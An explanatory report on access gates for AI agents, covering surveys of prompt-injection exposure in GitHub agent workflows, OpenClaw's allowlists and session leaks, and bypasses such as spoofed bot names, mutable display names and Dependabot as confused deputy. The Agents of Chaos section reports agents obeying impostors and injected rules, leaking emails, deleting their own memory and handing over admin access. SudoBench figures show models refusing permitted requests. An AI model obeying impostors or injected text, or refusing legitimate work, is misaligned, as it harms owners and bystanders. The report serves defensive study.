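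Turning off token-based publishing on npm could also have made the mix-up over tokens harmless. npm supports "trusted publishing", in which GitHub confirms the identity of the workflow that is publishing and npm accepts a short-lived credential instead of a stored token. Likhith says all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, but the advisory describes it as a change made after the attack. Either way, npm still accepted the old token. Plate concludes from the package's records that Cline had not turned off publishing by token, which npm strongly recommends doing once trusted publishing is set up.

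Aikido, Khan and Snyk (a security company that works with Cline) each published a list of fixes that begins with restricting the agent's tools. None of the lists includes restoring the write-access requirement, although Snyk names the open trigger as one of the two choices that made the workflow dangerous. RyotaK does advise against `allowed_non_write_users`, even in workflows with narrow permissions. Cline removed the agent and told Khan it was working on a safer design for any future one.

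## How common are trigger gates, and what do the surveys show about them?

Cline let any GitHub user start its agent. To find out how many other projects do the same, several research teams have searched workflow files from public GitHub repositories for checks on who can start the agent. These checks are common when the agent's tool supplies one and rare when the workflow's author has to write it. The teams' headline figures differ widely, mainly because they counted different sets of workflows.

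### Gates in the GHAgentCI dataset

Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, started from 196,938 repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes) and activity in the past year, chosen without regard to whether they used agents. In early October 2026 they copied the repositories and used a program to search the workflow files for signs of a coding agent, such as a call to claude-code-action or a shell command that starts Codex. They found 9,265 current workflows that used one of 12 named agents, mostly to review code or sort issues.

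Two of the researchers checked 576 of the program's matches by hand. They confirmed 99% of the matches to GitHub Agentic Workflows, 96% of those to a published action, and 82% of those to shell commands. The rate for shell commands was lower because some of the commands only installed an agent or mentioned its name.

Among workflows that start on an issue or a comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them. The share is only 55% among the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target`, which runs with secrets even on outsiders' pull requests. The program detected no restriction in the remaining 147 or so.

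It isn't clear what the 85% includes, because Ogenrwot and colleagues don't explain whether a workflow counts as restricted if its only gate is the one built into its tool. An owner who relies on claude-code-action's default check, for example, writes nothing about it in the workflow file. Ogenrwot and colleagues describe their flags for restrictions as exploratory rather than "ground truth", and the flags also can't show whether a restriction is strict enough for what the agent can do.

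### Few workflows declare token permissions

Only 19% of the workflows that start on an issue or a comment explicitly declare permissions for their GitHub token. On its face, this suggests that owners focus much more on who starts an agent than on what it can do afterwards.

But the other 81% don't necessarily have powerful tokens, because a job gets the repository's default permissions when its workflow file doesn't mention any. In February 2023, GitHub changed this default from read and write to read-only for new organisations, but left existing organisations and repositories as they were. Two identical workflow files can therefore produce tokens with very different permissions, and a survey of the files alone can't distinguish them.

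Workflows without agents also commonly omit permissions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that 71% of the workflows it analysed had no permissions declaration. The two samples differ too much to show that agent workflows are worse, but agent workflows probably omit permissions partly because developers generally accept GitHub's defaults.

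Workflows that start on a timer or by hand show the opposite pattern. They restrict who can trigger them less often and declare permissions more often. The lack of restrictions makes sense for timers, which have no caller to check. The permission declarations may come from the tools these workflows use. GitHub gives its Agentic Workflows read-only permissions by default, and the compiler writes those settings into the file. Agentic Workflows mostly run on timers. In *GH-AWTrace*, Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the surviving execution logs from a 90-day period, and 79% of the workflows with logs had run on a schedule.

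A count of files can mislead because some workflows run far more often than others. In the same logs, only 59 of the 6,040 workflows, or 1%, had been started by `pull_request_target`, but they produced 13% of the logs. They averaged about 1,250 logs each, against 53 for each scheduled workflow. A single ungated workflow in a busy repository can therefore give outsiders many more chances than dozens of ungated workflows in quiet ones.

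These logs don't show how often gates turn people away. More than a million of the downloaded archives were empty, and in most of the 2,900 that the researchers audited, GitHub had skipped every job. A gate can cause that, but GitHub's *Fork Support* explains that every job is also skipped when one of these workflows runs inside a fork, and the dataset includes forks.

### Which workflows pass outsiders' text to a model?

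A missing gate matters most when an outsider's text can reach the agent. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of this narrower problem, which they call agentic workflow injection. They collected 13,392 workflows that use AI actions and built a program, TaintAWI, to trace outsiders' text through each file.

The program traces text that an outsider controls, such as an issue's title or a pull request's description, through the workflow. It looks for two kinds of path. In the first, the text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools. In the second, the text enters a model's prompt, and a later script uses the model's reply to do something, such as add a label or run a command. The second kind can be dangerous even if the model has no tools, because the script acts on the model's reply.

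TaintAWI found at least one such path in 881 workflows. It then looked for guards, gates that stop an outsider from starting the run. It counted conditions written by the workflow's author and checks built into an action, unless the owner had opened those checks to everyone. It did not count prompts telling the model to ignore injected instructions.

Guards blocked the path in 362 of the 881 workflows, or 41%. An action's built-in check blocked it in 335 workflows, a condition written by the workflow's author blocked it in 56, and 29 of these workflows had both. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms.

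Wang and colleagues found a built-in setting for controlling callers in only 21 of 1,033 actions (2%). That share understates how many workflows have access to one, because 301 of the 1,033 actions don't call a language model and use is concentrated in a few products. Among the ten most popular actions, only claude-code-action and codex-action have a caller check, but they account for 5,704 of the 7,858 uses that the study lists for the ten (73%).

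### Exposure rates for five actions

Wang and colleagues report how many workflows use each popular action and how many confirmed exposures involve it. Dividing the number of exposures by the number of workflows gives a rough exposure rate for each action.

| Action | Checks the caller by default? | Workflows using it | Confirmed exposures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.25% |
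| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |

The two actions with a default check have the lowest rates. Anthropic's two actions provide the most informative comparison because they run the same agent and only one checks who triggered it. The action without the check has a rate about 35 times as high.

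### How much of the difference comes from the gate?

Part of the difference comes from how TaintAWI counts exposures. It treats a path as safe once it finds an effective guard, so an action that comes with a guard will have fewer recorded exposures even if the guard never stops an attack. The table can therefore show how many workflows lack a gate on a risky path, but not how well gates work.

A better test is to count guarded workflows as exposed when calculating claude-code-action's rate. Wang and colleagues don't break down the 362 guarded workflows by action, but at the extreme, all of them used claude-code-action. Adding them to the 13 confirmed exposures gives 375 out of 5,212, or 7.2%. That is close to the 8.8% for claude-code-base-action, and with only 227 workflows in that smaller group, chance could account for the remaining difference.

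The gate could therefore explain almost the whole gap between Anthropic's two actions. It explains less if many of the guarded workflows used other actions, because that would mean users of claude-code-action put outsiders' text into prompts less often. But most of the 335 built-in guards probably come from claude-code-action, since they must come from actions that have one, and claude-code-action has more than ten times as many workflows as codex-action.

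Owners may also have chosen the two actions for different purposes. Someone building a bot to answer strangers' issues has a reason to pick the base action, because the standard one refuses strangers unless the owner changes a setting. One of the confirmed cases was an issue-sorting workflow built on the base action by Dyad, a project with more than 20,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). If owners tend to choose the base action for such workflows, some of its higher rate is due to what the workflows are for rather than to the missing check.

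Differences in the job matter even more for ai-inference. Its exposures count only because a later script uses the model's output. Many of them come from a template GitHub once offered for summarising new issues, which pasted the model's reply directly into a shell command between single quotation marks. If an attacker got the model to include a quotation mark in its reply, the shell would treat the rest as commands. GitHub changed the template in late February 2026, but 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports came from workflows that still used the old version. Even if the researchers confirmed all 93, excluding those workflows would lower the rate for ai-inference only from 49% to about 43%.

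The figure for run-gemini-cli includes a risk that a caller check can't remove. Google's example workflow for scheduled triage gathered recent issues and put them in Gemini's prompt. A script then changed labels based on the reply without checking that it listed only issues Gemini had been asked to sort, so text in an outsider's issue could cause a different issue to be relabelled. The workflow was designed to run on a timer, so the outsider didn't need to start it. Google has since fixed the example.

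All five rates could be too low because TaintAWI follows only the text that a workflow file passes along. If the file gives the agent an issue number and the agent fetches the issue itself, TaintAWI records no path. Wang and colleagues recommend this arrangement as safer, although it didn't stop Aikido's attacks on Claude.

### Exposed workflows and attacked ones

An exposure is an opening that an attacker could use, and the study doesn't report how many anyone had used. Some were in projects that an attacker would have little reason to notice. Of the 343 previously unreported exposures, 156 were in repositories with no stars and no successful workflow runs, and Wang and colleagues gave priority to the other 187. They received 26 responses from maintainers, of which 24 concerned cases that the maintainers accepted or fixed. This supports the researchers' judgement that the flaws were real.

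The possible damage also varies. In 391 of the 496 confirmed cases, an attacker could change something on GitHub, which might mean only an unwanted label or comment. In 307, many of them the same cases, the attacker could influence a shell command or another tool. Access to a shell on a machine that holds secrets can lead to the kind of theft Cline suffered.

A guarded workflow can still be unsafe, because an authorised person may start the agent on text that an outsider wrote. Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) also consider these attacks in *Comment and Control*. They report that attackers could hijack 4,174 of the 112,568 workflows they collected in March 2026, more than eight times as many as Wang and colleagues confirmed. They don't separate the workflows that an outsider could start from those that needed an authorised person, so their count doesn't show how many gates would have failed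 this way.

Fendley and colleagues' total of 4,174 hijackable agent workflows is also hard to reconcile with the GHAgentCI dataset, which has roughly one agent workflow for every 21 repositories. At that rate, the 55,684 repositories they examined would contain only about 2,600 agent workflows, hijackable or not. Either their collection was much richer in agents or they used a broader definition of an agent workflow. Until someone explains the gap, it would be unwise to use their total to estimate how common the problem is across GitHub.

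### Why one study reports 85% and another 41%

GHAgentCI found gates in 85% of workflows and TaintAWI found them in 41%, but the two surveys cover different sets of workflows. GHAgentCI's figure covers agent workflows that start on an issue or a comment, whether or not the file passes an outsider's text to the agent. TaintAWI's covers only workflows in which it had already found a risky path, whatever event starts them. A project that keeps outsiders' text out of its prompts can therefore raise GHAgentCI's figure but doesn't appear in TaintAWI's.

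The studies also cover different tools, which accounts for most of the gap between 41% and 85%. GHAgentCI's figures cover 12 named coding agents and exclude general-purpose AI actions, which very probably include ai-inference. In TaintAWI's results, ai-inference accounts for 79% of the confirmed exposures. Excluding it leaves 103 confirmed exposures and 362 guarded workflows, so 78% have a guard. At most 27 of the guarded workflows could also have used ai-inference, because it has no check of its own and only those 27 relied solely on a guard written by the workflow's author. Excluding all 27 lowers the share to 76%.

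GHAgentCI also includes GitHub Agentic Workflows, which check the caller's role by default. These made up 27% of the agent workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues newly detected in the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.4% in the second quarter of 2025. TaintAWI covers only workflows that call a published AI action directly, so it would miss many of them. GHAgentCI's minimum of 300 commits favours established projects, which probably also raises its figure. TaintAWI's confirmed cases include repositories with few or no stars.

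The five months between the studies could also matter, but no one has measured the same workflows at both times. The number of agent workflows depends on when and how researchers count them. Wang and colleagues found 5,212 that used claude-code-action. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub for files that mention it and got about 30,300 results, nearly six times as many. Some of the difference is due to growth, and some may be due to method, since Wang and colleagues excluded forks and removed duplicates. Multiplying the May exposure rates by the September totals would not give a reliable number of exposed workflows.

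In TaintAWI's results, only 56 of the 881 workflows (6%) had an effective gate that the author had written, far below GHAgentCI's 85%. The 85% probably includes many checks that came with a tool, such as those that GitHub's compiler adds. If it counted only conditions that authors wrote, those authors would have to be far more careful than the ones Wang and colleagues studied.

### What the surveys imply for defaults

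The strongest evidence for building gates into tools is that developers rarely add their own. Of the 881 workflows with a risky path, 546 had no effective built-in guard, and developers had written one for only 27 of those (5%). Some of the other developers may have left the trigger open on purpose, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them had weighed the risk and accepted it.

Workflow authors don't appear to make up for this in their instructions to the agent. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) read the instructions in a sample of GitHub Agentic Workflows files and found that 9.4% addressed prompt injection. They didn't examine the settings above the instructions, where an owner would restrict callers or permissions, so the other files may still be well protected. That protection would come from the settings, many of which GitHub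 Agentic Workflows supplies by default.

A default is also easier to correct than an example. GitHub's fix to its issue-summary template didn't change the projects that had already copied the old version. If an action's developer adds a caller check in a new release, every workflow that follows the action's current version will get it without the owner editing a file. In the GHAgentCI dataset, however, 24% of the published actions used in workflows that start on an issue or a comment are tied to one exact version of the code. Security engineers recommend this because it stops a compromised action from spreading to its users, but it also means that these workflows won't get the new check until their owners update the version.

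Wang and colleagues recommend that developers of agent actions build in a check for write access or an allowlist, and require owners to opt in before anyone else can start the agent. This would help owners who never meant to serve the public. It would do less for owners who want the agent to respond to outsiders, because they will turn the check off, as Cline did. There may be many such owners, since 429 of the 496 confirmed exposures involve the title or body of an issue, which on a public repository often comes from someone without write access. For their workflows, the researchers' other advice matters more, especially that an action should return narrow output that a script can verify, such as labels from an approved list, instead of free text.

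## Does limiting who may talk to a chat agent make it safer?

On GitHub, a gate can check for write access because the site already records who may change the code. A messaging app can identify the account that sent a message, but it has no record of whether the sender should be able to search the agent owner's files, so the owner has to create a list of who may use the agent.

How much a list of permitted users helps depends on who would misuse the agent. It works well for a personal assistant, because most people who might attack it are strangers. It helps less when a team shares the agent, since colleagues can obtain each other's private information through it. It helps least with a public chatbot, where the abuser may be an ordinary customer.

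### OpenClaw's rules for direct messages

OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed, connects a language model to its owner's messaging accounts. OpenClaw checks each direct message before the model processes it, and the owner picks one of four modes for each messaging service.

| Mode | What happens to a stranger's direct message |
|---|---|
| `pairing` (the default) | OpenClaw replies with a code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender |
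| `allowlist` | OpenClaw ignores the message and sends no code |
| `open` | The model reads the message, provided that the allowlist contains an asterisk |
| `disabled` | OpenClaw ignores all direct messages, whoever sends them |

Suppose a colleague messages an OpenClaw agent on Telegram for the first time. In pairing mode, the colleague gets an eight-character code, and the owner approves the request by typing a command that includes the code. If the colleague reads the code out to the owner, the owner can be sure whose request it is. Codes expire after an hour, and OpenClaw keeps at most three requests waiting on each account. This limit stops strangers from sending the owner too many requests, but three strangers could fill the queue and keep a legitimate new user out until a code expires.

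If OpenClaw doesn't have an owner set yet, the first person approved becomes the agent's owner and gets access to privileged commands. Everyone approved afterwards can only chat, so it's important that the person setting up the agent pairs their own account first.

To open the agent to everyone, the owner must both choose the `open` mode and put an asterisk in the allowlist. If the allowlist names particular people instead, OpenClaw admits only those people even in `open` mode, so one careless change doesn't expose the agent. With the default settings, a stranger's message never reaches the model. But OpenClaw warns that prompt injection remains a risk even if only the owner can write to the agent, because the agent may read web pages and documents that strangers wrote.

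### Separate rules for groups

OpenClaw's *Groups* describes three further checks for group chats. OpenClaw first checks whether the owner has allowed the group, then whether the sender is on the group allowlist, and finally whether the message mentions the agent.

The check on the group matters because OpenClaw can use the owner's account. Without this check, anyone who added the owner to a new group could also bring the agent into it. The check on the sender stops other members of an allowed group from giving the agent orders. The mention requirement keeps the agent out of conversations that don't concern it, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can type the agent's name. Replying to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but the sender must still be on the allowlist.

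Approval for direct messages doesn't carry over to groups. Keeping separate approval lists makes sense because everyone in a group sees the agent's answer. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others (2026)*, a review of research on these assistants, reports that models leaked more in conversations among several people than in comparable one-to-one chats.

An owner can also remove the allowlist for a group. OpenClaw describes this as normal for a private room of family or teammates, but advises keeping it in rooms that strangers can join.

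OpenClaw's documentation distinguishes "trigger authorization", which is who can start the agent, from "context visibility", which is what else the model can read when it runs. By default, the allowlists control only who can start the agent. When a permitted member mentions the agent, the model may still receive messages from people who can't start it, as part of the chat history. A separate setting limits that history to messages from people on the allowlist.

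### How one shared session leaks

By default, OpenClaw puts everyone's direct messages into a single session, a running conversation that the model reads before it answers. This suits an owner who starts a task on a laptop and continues it from a phone, but it is no longer suitable once the owner approves a second person.

In an example from a copy of the documentation in openskynet, Alice tells the agent about a private matter, such as a medical appointment. Bob then asks the agent what they were talking about, and it may answer from Alice's messages because they are part of the same conversation. The gate has worked correctly, since both people had permission to write. This can happen even when nobody is prying. In an example from *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw (2026)*, a student asks a lab's agent who is free on Friday, and the answer may draw on another student's medical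 appointment.

The remedy is a setting that gives each sender a separate session on each messaging service. OpenClaw's *Session Management* recommends it whenever several people can message the agent, and OpenClaw's security audit suggests it too. However, approving a second person doesn't turn it on. An owner who keeps all the defaults and pairs with a colleague will control who can message the agent but will share a conversation with that colleague.

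Separate sessions keep conversations apart, but the people in them still share one agent and the computer it runs on. OpenClaw advises people who might attack each other to run separate installations. *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback*, an OpenClaw security advisory on OSV, reports that in some shared installations the agent's tools could reach more sessions than the operators intended.

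Long-term memory can bring the leak back, because the agent stores information for the whole team. *PiSAs (2026)*, a benchmark for agents with several users, tested one design that added a mixture of private and shared memory. The added memory raised the completeness of the agents' work by 14 to 25 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which information passed between users who weren't meant to share it, from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. Teams that want more complete work will find it hard to avoid these leaks by choosing their members carefully.

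*Authorization Before Context (2026)* proposes limiting what information reaches the agent as well as who may talk to it. The software labels each stored item with the people who may see it, and adds the item to the prompt only if everyone now in the conversation is on that label. The paper argues for filtering this early because later defences come too late once the model has read the item. That is slightly too strong, since a model can read a secret without revealing it, but keeping the secret then depends on the model's behaviour.

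A permitted user can also get an agent to fetch information the user can't fetch directly. *GreyZone (2026)* tested this on Clawith, a system in which a company's agents can message each other. Alice, an ordinary member of a group, could not contact a private agent called Meeseeks, but the group's shared agent, Morty, could. Morty at first refused to ask Meeseeks for the contents of a confidential memo. The automated attacker playing Alice then claimed to have authorization, and Morty accepted the claim. Morty's message to Meeseeks left out Alice's name and the earlier argument, and all three protected details leaked. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, except that the first deputy passed the request to a second, which had even less information for judging it.

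### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when many people can talk to an agent that belongs to one of them. The team set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a Discord account, and the team also encouraged the agents to set up email accounts. The agents could run any shell command and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

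Many of the successful attacks needed no technical skill. A researcher told Ash, an agent owned by someone else, that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the full text of nine other people's emails. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, listed files, ran commands and transferred data for someone who wasn't their owner, even when the request had no use to the owner.

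Other non-owners did damage without stealing anything. One got Ash to promise to keep a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The same researcher put a mail server out of action by sending more than ten messages with attachments of about 10 MB each.

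In the worst cases, researchers took control of the agent by impersonating its owner. One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files holding its memory and settings, changed its own name and handed over administrative access. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email all its contacts a false accusation about an invented person.

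A third researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could edit the document at any time, added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed these rules, tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server when the document listed them as banned.

The agents also resisted many attacks. One declined to spread disguised instructions to other agents, and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands failed. An agent refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails even after handing over their contents. When a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner, locked out by an impostor, both correctly rejected the story. But their reasoning was weak, because they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord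 account, which the impostor had supposedly taken over.

### What decided whether the agents obeyed?

The agents seem to have judged whether a request looked harmful more than whether the person had a right to make it. Jarvis had access to a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a Social Security number. It refused when a non-owner asked for the number, but disclosed it when the same non-owner asked for the whole email. Agents running the same model could also decide differently. When one researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the request, and Mira agreed to be stricter.

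An allowlist containing only the owner's permanent Discord ID would have stopped the Discord cases before the model read anything. The false "Chris" would have failed the check in the private channel too, since changing a display name doesn't change the ID. The allowlist wouldn't have stopped the emails, and once Ash had saved the link to the constitution, it could have read new rules there during a run the owner started.

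That allowlist would also have made the agents much less interesting, because a whole lab could no longer have worked with them. An owner who wants to share an agent with colleagues needs a way to give them less access than the owner has. OpenClaw lets the owner of a group agent restrict tools by sender, for example by denying shell commands to the group and restoring them for one member's ID. The researchers had set no limits on tools, so their results are closer to a worst case than to what a well-configured team assistant would do.

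The study also can't show how often such attacks succeed. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures in the agents, which a single example can demonstrate, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attack. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

### Can the model tell who is allowed to ask?

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, provide the measurement that the case studies lack. They first traced what information about the sender OpenClaw and three related systems pass to the model. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner and blocks a few owner-only tools if not, but the version they examined passed the model only the text of the message. This is deliberate. OpenClaw's security policy covers "a personal assistant (one trusted operator)", and its developers declined to change the behaviour.

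That finding may not hold for every OpenClaw setup. Ash could evidently see Discord IDs in a shared channel, and the option to restrict tools by sender is more fine-grained than any check Siu and colleagues describe. Still, an ID only identifies the speaker, so the model has to infer what that person is allowed to do.

The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. In one kind of pair, two employees make the same request for a file, and only one of them has permission. A model passes if it carries out the permitted request and not the other. In the other kinds, the request is in a document, and the two scenarios differ in either who wrote the document or what the agent may do.

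When the model gets no information about permissions, the two halves of a pair look identical to it. If it carries out such a request with probability p, it passes the pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, however capable the model is. The ten models that Siu and colleagues tested passed 5.8% of pairs and carried out both requests in 55%.

Siu and colleagues then told the models who had written each document and what the session's permissions were. The models held back on 86% of the forbidden requests, up from 40%, and passed 49% of pairs. They still failed to complete 37% of the permitted requests, sometimes because the file seemed sensitive, even though the user had the right to access it. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 and three other models held back on at least 98% of forbidden requests but completed at most 61% of permitted ones, while Grok 4.20 completed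 79% of permitted requests but held back on only 32% of forbidden ones.

If ordinary software had blocked every forbidden action, the models would have passed 63% of pairs. The remaining failures were permitted tasks that the models didn't complete, which blocking can't fix. Siu and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may well use the information better, but no model can use information it never receives. For a shared agent, the software therefore has to keep the sender's identity after the gate lets a message through, and check it again when the agent tries to act.

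### Grok's paywall

A company that runs a public chatbot wants strangers to use it, and the victim of misuse may be someone who has never used it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, edited images on the social network X for anyone who tagged it in a post. Users had it produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. TechSpot cites an estimate of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Britain's Internet Watch Foundation found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

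xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) notes that users then had to supply full account and payment details. According to DW, the change was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Such a paywall can deter abuse by making users easier to trace, and it excludes people who won't pay.

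The new restriction applied only when users tagged Grok in a post, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, and Grok's website and app still made images for free.

Even a paywall on every entry point would not have checked for the relevant permission, which must come from the person in the picture. A subscription to X gives nobody a right over another person's photograph, whereas write access on GitHub gives a person the right to change the code. X can't tell from a requester's account whether the person pictured has agreed.

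On 14 January, X announced as a second step that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including subscribers. It would also stop users from generating such images of real people where they are illegal. According to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), X kept the paywall as an "extra layer of protection".

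The block on editing is a run-time limit, and it addresses the harm better because it applies to the request, whoever makes it. But the software will sometimes be wrong about whether a picture shows a real person or what counts as revealing. The restriction by location is partly a gate again, because it depends on where the user is. Someone in a country that permits the picture can still get it, even if the person pictured lives in a country that doesn't.

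It is hard to say how much either step reduced the abuse. The estimate of 6,700 images an hour predates the paywall, and there appears to be no comparable public count from afterwards. A fall in requests made by tagging Grok wouldn't show that the paywall worked, because users could have moved to the free routes.

Officials objected more to the images than to who could make them. The British government told the regulator Ofcom to consider every option, including an effective ban. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* reports that ministers warned X of heavy fines or blocking. The paywall did not settle the matter, and within five days X announced restrictions on what subscribers could do. By then, California's attorney general had opened an investigation into xAI, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries.

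### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters, restricted access to protect the users it excludes. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit as the date approached. Teenagers could still use the characters to make things like videos and stories. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the restriction as in force from 25 November.

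Character.AI first tried limiting what minors could discuss. In October 2024, on the day a family sued over a user's death, it introduced changes to keep minors out of sexual dialogues, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, it banned minors from open-ended chat altogether. The ban makes sense if the danger is a young person's attachment to a character, which can grow over many conversations that would each pass a content filter.

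An age gate is harder to enforce than OpenClaw's allowlist. The owner of a personal assistant usually knows the people on the list, and a stranger can't get onto it by making a claim about themselves. Character.AI has to judge the ages of millions of people it doesn't know, and the teenagers it wants to exclude have a reason to lie. Before the ban took effect, users typed in their own date of birth and nobody verified it, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site.

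Character.AI said it would add stronger age checks. According to a Verge report reproduced in techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, the company built a model that estimates age from the kinds of characters a user chooses, combined with other information. The company also uses outside age-checking tools. Estimating age from behaviour avoids asking every adult for identification. But a new user has little behaviour to judge, so this part of the check may work only after they have chatted for a while. A teenager who knows how it works could also choose characters that adults tend to prefer.

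Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the announcement, although child-safety advocates praised the ban. Figures on how often the checks miss minors and wrongly flag adults would help answer those questions, but none seem to be public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the check catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would miss 10 minors and flag 45 adults, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults. A stricter check would catch more minors but also require more adults to prove their age.

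A minor whom the age check misses gets the adult service, without the two-hour limit or other restrictions meant for teenagers. Their safety then depends on how the characters behave towards someone the company believes is an adult.

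## How can an outsider get past the identity check?

Gates on coding and chat agents have better information about users than Character.AI, which has to guess their ages, because GitHub or the messaging app has already identified the account behind each event. Researchers have still found many ways past them. Some gates trusted a name that anyone could take, some trusted a bot that outsiders could direct, and some treated an empty list of allowed users as permission for everyone. In other cases, an outsider could start an agent that was open to anyone and use it to reach one that only maintainers can start.

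### App names on GitHub

GitHub Apps act under account names that end in "[bot]". In January 2026, the write-access check in Anthropic's claude-code-action approved any account with that ending without looking up its permissions. An outsider could pass this check because anyone can create an App, and an App can open issues on public repositories that have never installed it. RyotaK, who discovered the flaw and described it publicly on 1 June 2026, understands why the check seemed reasonable, since administrators usually install the Apps that work on their repository.

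The flaw affected workflows that run the action in agent mode, which follows a prompt written in the workflow file. The action's tag mode, which responds when someone mentions Claude in an issue or comment, had a second check that rejected Apps by looking up whether the account belonged to a person. Agent mode lacked that check, so an owner could be exposed with every access setting at its default if the workflow started on something an App can do, such as opening an issue.

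Getting past the identity check only started the run, and the attacker still had to steer Claude. RyotaK did this with an issue that looked like an error message. Anthropic ran agent mode in the action's own repository, where a successful attacker could have obtained a token that can change the code. A malicious change could have spread to every project using the action, except those that tie it to one exact version of its code, so RyotaK slightly overstates the risk in writing that every project would have been compromised. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding the second check to agent mode. It rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $4,800 for them.

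Wiz found that even with both checks in place, an outsider could get through with just a name if the owner had listed a specific bot in `allowed_bots` and nobody held that bot's name on GitHub. The outsider could register an App under the name and inherit the trust given to the bot. Wiz calls these "Dangling GitHub Apps", by analogy with abandoned web domains that a stranger takes over.

OpenAI's codex-action checked for the same ending, but only if the owner had turned on `allow-bots`. Wiz's bypasses therefore worked only if an owner had loosened a setting, while RyotaK's worked with the default settings. In response, OpenAI tightened its rule for bots and Anthropic clarified its documentation.

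Both actions already checked whether people had write access, which is a better test. An App that the owner never installed would fail that check, whatever its name.

### Display names in chat apps

OpenClaw's developers made a similar mistake with the names of people. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the code that receives messages from chat services. OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each of 15 services, and each adapter has its own version of the allowlist check. The paper traces the flaws in this code to the recurring mistake of identifying senders by something they can change.

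According to OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames*, OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.13 could match a Telegram sender's username against the allowlist. Telegram usernames can pass from one person to another, so anyone who acquired a trusted username would also have gained access to the agent. OpenClaw now accepts only Telegram's permanent numeric IDs, and its security audit warns owners whose lists still contain usernames.

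The Slack, Discord and Matrix adapters could match display names against the list, as OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86*, NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) describe. This is easier to exploit than username matching, because attackers can change their own display name to one on the list without waiting for someone to give up a username. The first stable version with the Slack fix was 2026.5.3, and the Discord flaw lasted until 2026.5.7. If the version numbers are dates, OpenClaw's developers fixed the mistake for Telegram more than two months before they fixed it for Slack and Discord.

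In the Agents of Chaos study, a false display name fooled the model behind the agent Ash. In these adapters, the same error was in ordinary code, in the check that was supposed to keep impostors from reaching the model.

Owners like names because they can't tell from a column of long numbers whom they have let in. The software can show the current name beside each ID but compare only the ID.

### Borrowing Dependabot's identity

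Permanent IDs don't help if the account is genuine but an outsider can direct what it does. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's outside packages, opens a pull request for each update. Many teams let it past their gates so they don't have to approve every request by hand. They often do this by testing `github.actor`, which names the account behind the latest event.

That account may not have written the code. Synacktiv's *GitHub Actions exploitation* explains that the field refers to the last identity that acted on the pull request. An outsider can use Dependabot as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, by prompting it to refresh a pull request that contains the outsider's own changes. The resulting event carries Dependabot's name, so the check lets the outsider's code through.

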